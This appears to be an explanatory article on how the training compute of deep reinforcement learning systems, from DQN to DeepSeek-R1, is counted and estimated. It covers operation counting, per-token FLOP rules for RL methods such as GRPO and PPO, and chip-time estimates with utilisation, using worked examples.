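# Compute budgets of deep reinforcement learning systems from DQN to DeepSeek-R1, and how they were estimated

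## What is counted in a reinforcement learning compute budget

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. DeepMind drew wide attention to the method in 2013 with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

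The compute budget of a deep reinforcement learning system is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers often leave this number out of their papers, so many of the available figures are outsiders' estimates based on published details. The figures range from about 2.3 × 10^15 operations for DQN on a single game to more than 10^24 for the language model on which DeepSeek built R1, a factor of more than 400 million.

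OpenAI argued in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* that the compute used to train a single model is the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are, more so than chip speed or data centre size. This number is harder to define for reinforcement learning, because training involves several kinds of work and people disagree about which to count.

### Units

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs by running at 10^15 operations per second (one petaflop/s) for a whole day, which is 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19. Despite the "/s" in its name, it measures an amount of computation, much as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy.

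DQN's training compute of 2.3 × 10^15 operations, divided by the 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a petaflop/s-day, is about 2.7 × 10^-5 petaflop/s-days. A machine running at one petaflop/s would complete the training in 2.3 seconds.

Differences in notation, rounding and counting can cause errors in compute estimates. OpenAI's worked examples use "PF" for both a chip's speed and an amount of 10^15 operations in the same calculation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI systems, rounds the petaflop/s-day up to 10^20 FLOP, which is 16% too high. Some software tools also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, according to the guide, while chip makers and Epoch AI count two. Confusing these conventions can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

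Chips also run faster when they calculate in lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for the database, counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Two systems with equal FLOP totals may therefore have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

### Forward and backward passes

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for a piece of text. The first layer multiplies them by its own numbers, called parameters, then adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training consists of changing the layers' parameters. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, three for each output, so using it once takes six multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 12 FLOP.

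As a rule of thumb, a language model also performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Networks for images apply the same parameters at many places in the picture, so they perform more operations per parameter.

The forward pass runs the network from input to output. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change. It starts from the error in the output and goes back through the layers, with two calculations at each layer: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed for the calculations at the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass, and learning from an example takes about three times as much as only running the network on it. These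 ratios are approximate. For example, Epoch AI points out that the first layer can skip the second calculation because no layer comes before it. Updating the parameters adds little compute, since it usually happens once for a large batch of examples.

### The loop and its costs

In supervised learning, the examples and their correct answers exist before training starts. The same is true of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Each token goes through a forward and a backward pass, and these passes account for nearly all the compute.

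Reinforcement learning has to produce much of its own data. The network in training, called the policy, plays a game or answers a question, and each such attempt is a rollout. For an Atari player the actions are joystick moves. For a language model each token is an action, as *RLBoost* (2025) describes it, so a long answer is a long series of moves. Every token of a rollout costs at least a forward pass. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, stress that this expense recurs: the policy changes with every update, so it must keep generating fresh rollouts. (DQN is a partial exception, since it stores old play and learns from it repeatedly.)

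Each rollout then needs a score. A video game keeps its own score, and a short program can check a sum, both with almost no compute. When no such rule exists, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained to grade answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore splits the total into rollout, update and reward compute.

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), scoring uses almost all the compute. A small model learns to suggest concepts that help a large, fixed model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the large model writes 1,024 answers and a judge model grades each one. Training updates neither the large model nor the judge.

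Other models may also process the rollout. A reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. A critic predicts the remaining reward. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes a workflow in which the reference, critic and reward models each make one forward pass over every answer. The update then runs a forward and backward pass over the rollouts for both the policy and the critic.

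*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating a rollout, one for the reference model, and a forward and backward pass for the update. The update is equivalent to three forward passes, so the total is five and rollouts take roughly a fifth of the operations. Adding a critic and a reward model of the same size as the policy doubles the total to ten, because they require two more forward passes to process the answers and the equivalent of three to update the critic.

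Rollouts account for a much larger share of training time than of training FLOP. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step; in their own tests the share was 49%, or 58% when the answers were longer. The time and FLOP shares differ because a language model must generate its tokens one after another, while a helper model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this difference as the main reason generation is slow. Chips are idle for much of a rollout, so the share of time rollouts take is a poor estimate of their share of the FLOP.

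A fifth is not a safe figure for every system either. In tasks that run over many turns, the model may have to process the growing conversation again at each turn, and Gholipour and colleagues count this computation as part of the rollout. Some methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when every attempt earns the same score, even though the compute has already been used. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a language model on customer-service tasks and stopped an attempt once a small predictor could forecast its outcome with high confidence. This cut training FLOP by up to 47.3%, and the model did about as well as one trained on complete attempts.

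### Choices of scope

A hypothetical project shows how widely accurate compute totals can differ. A team downloads a one-billion-parameter language model, which its makers pretrained on 100 billion tokens, and trains it to solve arithmetic puzzles. In one run, the model writes a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A short program checks the answers, a reference model of the same size processes each answer once, and the model being trained learns from each answer once. The team does five such runs with different settings and releases the model from the last.

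A forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter per token, and a forward and backward pass together take six. The rollouts of one run therefore take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the reference model takes another 2 × 10^18, and the updates take 6 × 10^18. Pretraining took 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of the final run | 6 × 10^18 | 0.07 |
| Updates and rollouts of the final run | 8 × 10^18 | 0.09 |
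| The final run with its reference model | 1 × 10^19 | 0.12 |
| All five runs | 5 × 10^19 | 0.58 |
| The final run and the base model | 6.1 × 10^20 | 7.1 |
| All five runs and the base model | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.5 |

The largest total is over a hundred times the smallest, and each is a defensible measure of how much compute the training took.

Estimates differ on whether to count rollouts. The formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* includes them. OpenAI's figure for DQN leaves out the compute used to play the games and counts only training updates, multiplying the network's operations per example by five million updates of 32 examples each. Methods with the same number of rollouts can also use different amounts of compute. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) give every training method they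 compare eight attempts per task, but under their own method the model also writes reflections on an attempt and edits to its notes, which requires additional forward passes.

Helper models take compute to train and to run. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, criticizes compute rules because they tend to miss the training and running of reward models, as well as the larger "teacher" models whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Epoch AI acknowledges in the article that its own estimates leave out ancillary work such as generating synthetic training data.

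The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count compute differently. For deciding whether a model falls into the law's highest risk class, they include the compute used to generate non-public training data, even discarded samples, but exclude the training of reward models and critics. For models outside that class, they count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Rollouts seem to count under the wider definition, but it is debatable whether they count under the narrower one.

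DeepMind trained a separate DQN network for each Atari game, so "the compute of DQN" can mean the compute for one game or for the whole set. A budget may also include or exclude failed and abandoned runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* leaving out discarded versions of a model, which would remove four of the invented team's five runs. The Forum would also leave out calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory, reasoning that they don't improve the model's abilities.

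**The base model.** DQN began with random parameters, so it has no earlier training to include, whereas R1 began as a pretrained language model. Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's total and also records later fine-tuning in a separate column. In the invented project, the base model accounts for 98% of the final run's total, so a reader who took that total as the compute used for reinforcement learning would overestimate it by a factor of about 60.

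A compute budget can cover only the final training run, or it can also include the smaller trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models that developers pay for beforehand. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

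Simulators, such as game engines and the sandboxes where models test their code, usually run on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists interaction with environments among the resources a project must plan for, but OpenAI's compute figure for DQN doesn't include the Atari emulator. Even if it did, a count of floating-point operations would miss much of a simulator's work, which is logic and bookkeeping.

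The omission hardly matters for the invented project. If checking an answer takes a tenth of a second on a processor core that performs 10^10 operations per second, checking a million answers takes 10^15 operations, one ten-thousandth of the run. A detailed 3D game or a large software build would need far more, and the added burden would appear mainly as processor hours and as time AI chips spend idle while they wait for the result.

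## Estimating compute by counting operations

Operation counting works out training compute from the structure of a network and the number of examples it learned from. The estimator counts the multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) in one forward pass and doubles the count to get FLOP. Multiplying by three brings in the backward pass, and multiplying by the number of examples gives the total. OpenAI illustrates this with ResNet, an image-recognition network that performs 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image. Its training went through 1.2 million images 128 times:

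11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 128 = 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP

Counting operations requires no information about the chips. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever a paper gives enough detail, because estimates from chips and training time usually require a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used.

### Counting layer by layer

If a paper doesn't state the operations in a forward pass, the estimator has to add them up from the layers. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M parameters, and each takes part in one multiply-add, so a forward pass takes

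2 × N × M FLOP.

A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter covers K × K pixels in all C channels (a colour picture has three: red, green and blue), which makes K² × C multiply-adds at each position. If the picture measures H × W pixels and the filter moves S pixels at a time, it stops at about H × W / S² positions. With D filters, a forward pass takes about

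2 × K² × C × D × H × W / S² FLOP.

For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels and a layer with eight 4 × 4 filters that move two pixels at a time, the formula gives 2 × 16 × 3 × 8 × 1,024 / 4 = 196,608 FLOP. The exact number is a little lower, because a filter that stays inside the picture fits in only 15 × 15 = 225 positions. Each of the eight filters performs 48 multiply-adds at each position, which makes 86,400 multiply-adds, or 172,800 FLOP, in total. If the layer's 1,800 outputs feed a fully connected layer with 100 outputs, the second layer takes another 360,000 FLOP. The forward pass of this two-layer network then takes 532,800 FLOP. Learning from one picture takes about 1.6 million FLOP, and learning from ten million pictures takes about 1.6 × 10^13.

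The convolutional layer has 384 parameters and the fully connected layer has 180,000, but the convolutional layer still performs about half as many operations because it uses each parameter at 225 positions. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports that convolutional agents for simple video games took about 2,100 FLOP per parameter for every step of play. Its agent for the strategy game Dota 2 took 8 FLOP per parameter per step and was built on an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

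The convolution formula is also easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's method page leaves out the filter size and squares the height and width of the image. Epoch AI's older guide has the right formula in its table but makes the same mistake in a worked example, which uses images of 400 × 400 pixels with five channels, and 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels that move two pixels at a time. The example gives 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP per image for this layer, while the formula in the table gives 1.6 × 10^8. Correcting this layer and adding the 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP per image of the LSTM layer that follows reduces the example's training total from 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^16, a factor of about 700.

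### The 6 × parameters × tokens rule

Language models allow a much shorter calculation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it for the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In a standard layer, the attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, has four tables of d × d parameters. The rest of the layer has two tables of d × 4d. That makes 12d² parameters per layer, and each takes part in one multiply-add per token. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N FLOP per token in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass:

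training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, a model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096 has 12 × 40 × 4,096² ≈ 8 × 10^9 parameters. Training it on 100 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

People count N differently when they apply the rule. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which holds d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, while DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Looking up a token in the table takes no arithmetic, but at its output the model has to score every token in the vocabulary, which takes two FLOP per entry of a table of the same size. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this scoring adds under 3% to the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model. But a model with eight layers and a width of 512 has 25 million parameters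 in its layers and 26 million in the table, so leaving the table out would halve the estimate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies this omission as a source of systematic error for small models.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Such a model splits parts of its layers into many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the others perform no operations for that token. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Using the full number would make the estimate 18 times too high.

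The rule also ignores the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put this work at 2 × layers × text length × d FLOP per token in the forward pass. Divided by the 24 × layers × d² FLOP that the parameters take, it comes to

text length / (12 × d).

In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention adds 2% to the compute for texts of 1,000 tokens and 10% for texts of 5,000. At about 49,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as the parameters do, so the rule gives half the true figure. Kaplan and colleagues describe the extra compute as relatively small when d is greater than a twelfth of the text length, but at that limit attention already adds 100%.

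In some designs, attention takes as much compute as the parameters at much shorter context lengths. Epoch AI estimates that this happens for a newly generated token once about 50,000 tokens precede it in Meta's Llama 3 70B, but only about 5,000 in DeepSeek-V3. V3 stores earlier tokens in compressed form, which saves memory but adds arithmetic during generation. The backward pass largely avoids this extra arithmetic because training processes a whole text at once, which makes it practical to decompress the tokens. The rule is therefore more misleading for V3's rollouts than for its updates.

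### The cost of a reinforcement learning step

The factor of 6 covers only learning. Generating the rollout adds a forward pass, so *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) uses a factor of 8 instead for agents that learn the dungeon game NetHack by playing it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) multiplies the FLOP per frame (one observation of the game) by the number of frames, without using the parameter count. This method also suits convolutional networks, though for an agent that plans several moves ahead, the estimate may need to include the planning steps.

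Counts for language models trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question, mostly range from 8 to 12 FLOP per parameter per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8, with 2 for generation and 6 for the update. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds 2 for a reference model, for a total of 10. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also counts 10, but its extra 2 is for a separate forward pass through the policy instead of a reference model. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated it, and training software often uses this separate pass to compute the old probabilities. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes both the reference model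 and the separate pass, and counts 12.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) counts one forward pass by the policy, one by the reference model and one backward pass. It leaves out generation, which would be right only if the pass that generated the answer could also be used for the update. In practice, one program usually generates the answers and another processes them again for learning, so this count is probably 2 too low.

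PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older method that also trains a critic. If the critic is as large as the policy, its predictions add 2 and its update adds 6. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 16 for PPO without generation and 18 with it.

| Count | Generation | Old probabilities | Reference model | Critic | Policy update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* | 2 | – | – | – | 6 | 8 |
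| *Neural Thickets*, GRPO | – | – | 2 | – | 6 | 8 |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 2 | – | 2 | – | 6 | 10 |
| *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* | 2 | 2 | – | – | 6 | 10 |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 12 |
| *Neural Thickets*, PPO | – | – | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| *Unlocking the Critic*, PPO | 2 | 2 | – | 8 | 6 | 18 |

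*sGPO* (2026) itemises 10 but uses 12 to allow for overhead and inefficient software. The increase is hard to justify in a count of operations, because inefficient software mostly lengthens a run without adding to the arithmetic the model needs.

By operation count, an update should take three times as long as a forward pass, and timings in *Unlocking the Critic* roughly confirm this. The policy's update took 160 seconds per step and its separate forward pass took 43, while the critic's took 151 and 38. The measured ratio was therefore about four.

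Helper models can differ in size from the policy, so Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give each model its own term. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) keeps the tokens generated apart from the tokens learned from, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the update by the number of times training goes through each batch of rollouts. Together these give a general formula:

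FLOP ≈ 2 × N × G + 2 × H × R + 6 × k × (N + V) × U

N is the number of active parameters in the policy, and G is the number of tokens it processes to generate the rollouts. H is the combined size of all models that make a forward pass over the finished rollouts, and R is the number of tokens they process. V is the size of the critic, or zero if there is no critic. U is the number of tokens in the rollouts used for training, and k is the number of times each rollout is used.

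Generation's share of the compute falls as k rises. With a reference model, a separate pass for the old probabilities and no critic, a policy that learns once from each rollout takes 12 FLOP per parameter per token, 17% of it for generation. Learning four times raises the total to 30 FLOP and lowers generation's share to 7%. Hilton and colleagues used both kinds of training. Their Dota 2 agent learned once from each step of play, with two forward passes and one backward pass, so acting took a quarter of the compute. For the simpler video games, they used a method that goes through the data repeatedly, with nine forward and seven backward passes per step. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes, this is equivalent to 23 forward passes, only one of which was needed to act. Assuming that the data was used only once would give an estimate almost six times too low.

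### A worked example

Suppose a company trains the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 250 steps. Each step has 100 problems with eight answers each, for a total of 200,000 answers. A problem and one answer together average 5,000 tokens, so the policy processes 10^9 tokens. A reward model with one billion parameters grades every answer. For a quarter of the problems, all eight answers receive the same grade, so the software drops those problems. The policy computes the old probabilities for the remaining 7.5 × 10^8 tokens, a reference model of the same size processes them, and the policy trains on them twice.

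| Operation | Calculation | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the answers | 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 14.0% |
| Grade the answers | 2 × 10^9 × 10^9 | 0.2 × 10^19 | 1.8% |
| Compute old probabilities | 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 10.5% |
| Run the reference model | 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 10.5% |
| Update the policy twice | 2 × 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^8 | 7.2 × 10^19 | 63.2% |
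| Total | | 11.4 × 10^19 | 100% |

The run takes 1.14 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.3 petaflop/s-days. Including attention would add about 10% at this length. The shortcut of 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token gives 8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 30% too low, mainly because it includes only one training pass over the answers.

### Where the count goes wrong

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on numbers that papers often omit. A reader who knows that the run above had 250 steps still needs the batch size to calculate how many answers the model generated, and any error in the batch size changes the total by the same proportion. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI had to take the number of questions per batch from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and calls this the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

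Papers are more likely to give the maximum length of a rollout than the average. Using the maximum overestimates compute by an amount that depends on the task. In one run in *Unlocking the Critic*, the limit was 4,096 tokens and answers averaged 3,300 to 3,500, so using the limit would make the estimate about a fifth too high. In their customer-service experiments, Gill and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns of 2,048 tokens each, or about 205,000 tokens per conversation. Judging by the number of tokens they trained on, the conversations averaged between 7,000 and 17,000 tokens.

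Prompts cause a smaller discrepancy. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts the prompt again with every answer, while *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* counts only the tokens the model writes. For a 500-token prompt and a 1,500-token answer, leaving out the prompt lowers the estimate by a quarter.

Discarded rollouts take compute but are barely reflected in a description of the training data. *Reuse your FLOPs* considers problems so hard that the model needs many attempts to produce one correct answer. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts of equal length, generating all the attempts takes 200 FLOP per parameter for each token of the correct answer, while training on that answer takes 6.

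The experiments of Gill and colleagues show the same effect. Without early stopping, the policy processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation and learned from only 0.108 billion, so generation took 89% of the 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Dropping groups of attempts with equal scores accounts for at most a factor of 2.5 in the difference between the token counts. The rest probably comes from rereading the growing conversation at each turn. An estimate based only on the number of tokens in the training data, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, would be 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a sixth of the actual figure.

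An estimate also has to account for which calculations the software repeats or reuses. To save memory, the software may discard intermediate results during an update and recompute them, which raises the update's compute from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. If each rollout is used for only one update, the separate pass for the old probabilities is unnecessary, because the policy hasn't changed yet and the update's own forward pass gives the same numbers. *Unlocking the Critic* kept this redundant pass so that the runs it compared would match. Its proposed method also uses the critic's predictions as the reward, so the reward needs no separate pass.

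Even the 6 for an update is too high when developers use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only a small set of added parameters. The backward pass can then skip computing gradients for the frozen parameters, which lowers the figure to about 4. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* makes a smaller reduction, to a little over 85% of the full compute. Gill and colleagues used LoRA but counted the full 6. Correcting this would lower their total by only about 4%, because updates were a small part of it.

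## Estimating compute from chips and training time

A paper that omits the number of tokens or the batch size may still name the chips and the training time. The chip-time method starts from there:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Papers sometimes give the number of chips multiplied by the training time, as chip-hours or chip-days. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the run achieved on operations the model needs, and it is often a guess. When Epoch AI analysed 63 leading models released since 2018, it had utilisation figures for only 22.

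OpenAI demonstrates the method on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for five to six days. OpenAI took the middle of that range, 475,200 seconds, and assumed 33% utilisation:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI rounds that to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations instead gives 0.0054, based on 1.2 million images, 90 passes through them and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. (These rounded inputs give 0.0056.) Dividing the counted operations by the number the cards could have done at peak speed gives a utilisation of about 32%, close to the assumed 33%. OpenAI warns that the method can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

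When a paper gives only the maximum number of chips, multiplying it by the training time can overestimate compute. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian language model trained on up to 512 NVIDIA A100 chips. One stage lasted about 20 hours and used about 2,000 chip-hours, far fewer than the 10,240 it would have used if all 512 chips had run throughout. When the number of chips changes during training, total compute is the sum of the formula's results for each period.

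### Peak speed and number formats

Chips calculate faster in number formats with fewer bits. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 67 TFLOP/s (67 × 10^12 operations per second) in the 32-bit format FP32, 1,979 in the 16-bit format BF16 and 3,958 in the 8-bit format FP8. But the BF16 and FP8 figures apply only with sparsity, a technique in which half the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, and Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* specification page notes that the values are half as large without it.

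The European Commission (2025) gives an example that shows how much the format matters. A language model took 370,000 H100-hours, and the Commission assumes 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation. Keeping the hours and the utilisation but changing the peak gives very different totals:

| Peak speed used | TFLOP/s | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| BF16 | 989 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
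| FP8 | 1,979 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| FP8 with sparsity, used by mistake | 3,958 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

If a paper doesn't name the number format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit calculation on tensor cores (circuits for multiplying matrices) wherever the chip benefits from them. For chips without them, it assumes FP16 if the chip gains from it and the model appeared after June 2017, and FP32 otherwise. Epoch AI made this kind of guess for ImageGPT, an image-generating model for which OpenAI had disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip-time. At 125 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

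The utilisation figure has to refer to the same peak as the one used in the estimate. An H100 that sustains 400 TFLOP/s runs at 40% of its BF16 peak but only 20% of its FP8 peak, so combining the 40% with the FP8 peak would double the estimate. Many runs mix formats, and for these Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggest using the format of the matrix multiplications, since the other operations add very little compute.

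### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units are always busy. In practice they wait for data from memory, for earlier calculations to finish and for results from other chips. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), H100s training a language model averaged 558 TFLOP/s, or 56% of the BF16 peak. That is high, given that even a program that only multiplies matrices reaches about 795 TFLOP/s, or 80%.

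Interruptions lower the average further. The developer Reflection pretrained its mixture-of-experts model Beam on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily and 18% on average, because the software needed time to get back up to speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. With Reflection's peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, a reconstruction of the compute is

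6,144 × 1.89 × 10^6 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting operations for 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate from chips and training time agrees to within 10%, but only because Reflection published both the utilisation and the lost time.

Without such figures, estimators rely on rules of thumb. OpenAI's 2018 analysis usually assumed 33% utilization for GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for training) and 17% for ordinary processors, based on its own experience. Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs spread over many chips, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models. Beam's 18% is below both ranges, and the 21% for EngGPT2's main stage is below Epoch AI's. An outsider who assumed 40% for Beam without knowing about the interruptions would estimate 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, three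 times the operation count. That estimate would put Beam just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which EU law presumes a model belongs in its highest risk class.

The formula needs model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of tokens processed per second times the FLOP the model needs per token, divided by the peak speed. The "GPU utilisation" shown in monitoring software can't replace MFU because it can stay high while a chip is mostly moving data (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026).

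### Generating text at one per cent of peak

Reinforcement learning makes utilisation much harder to estimate, because a language model generates its rollouts one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read all the active parameters from memory. In BF16, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two floating-point operations (FLOP), so a chip generating a single answer performs about one FLOP per byte it reads. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes and perform 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so it would need to perform about 295 FLOP per byte to reach its peak. Generating one answer therefore uses about 0.3% of that peak. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which the chip can read about 210 times a second, so it can generate a single answer at no more than about 210 tokens per second.

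Generating many answers at once raises this ratio, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. With 64 answers, it reaches 64 FLOP per byte, enough for about 22% of peak speed. Attention gains much less, because each answer has its own earlier tokens to read. *GQLA* (2026) puts standard attention during generation at about one FLOP per byte. NVIDIA's H20-3e, an export chip with about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, needs only about 31 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, so the same rollouts could show much higher utilisation on it than on an H100.

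*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, reports two-hour tests in which eight A100 chips generated answers while another eight trained the model. With the institute's older software, the generating chips reached 0.30% of their peak arithmetic speed and generated 881 tokens per second. Better software raised these figures to 1.01% and 2,949, so the same chip-time could represent more than three times as many operations. In the faster setup, the generating chips used 43% of their memory bandwidth, which is consistent with memory being the main constraint. Assuming OpenAI's usual 33% of peak arithmetic speed for that setup would overestimate the compute used for generation by a factor of about 33.

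Time measurements give a rough estimate of chip utilization over a whole training step. In *RollPacker* (2025), rollouts took about 70% of each step on 32 H800 chips. If a reference model and the update fill the other 30% and run at 40% of peak, they perform 12% of the operations the chips could have done during the whole step. By the count in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they account for 8 of every 10 FLOP, so generation adds 3% and the whole step runs at 15% of peak. Assuming 40% throughout would make the compute estimate 2.7 times too high. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model. The same calculation then gives 4.5% for the step and about 1% for generation, so assuming 40% would make the estimate nine times too high.

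### Waiting for the longest answer

Much of the low utilisation comes from chips that finish their answers and then sit idle until the longest one is done. In tests by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (*TAILROLL*, 2026), half the answers in one workload took 5 seconds or less, but the longest answer in one step took 94 seconds. Across the workloads, idle time made up 17% to 57% of the rollout phase. *BatchGen* (2026) describes an extreme case with DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20 chips, where the last few answers (eight at most), each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30% to 80% of the rollout time.

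Adding chips doesn't much reduce the time it takes to generate the longest answer in a batch. In *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), doubling the number of chips for rollouts made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. If those chips made up the whole cluster, the run would take 54% to 67% more chip-time for the same number of FLOP. Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that waiting for simulators and other outside software can add to the delay.

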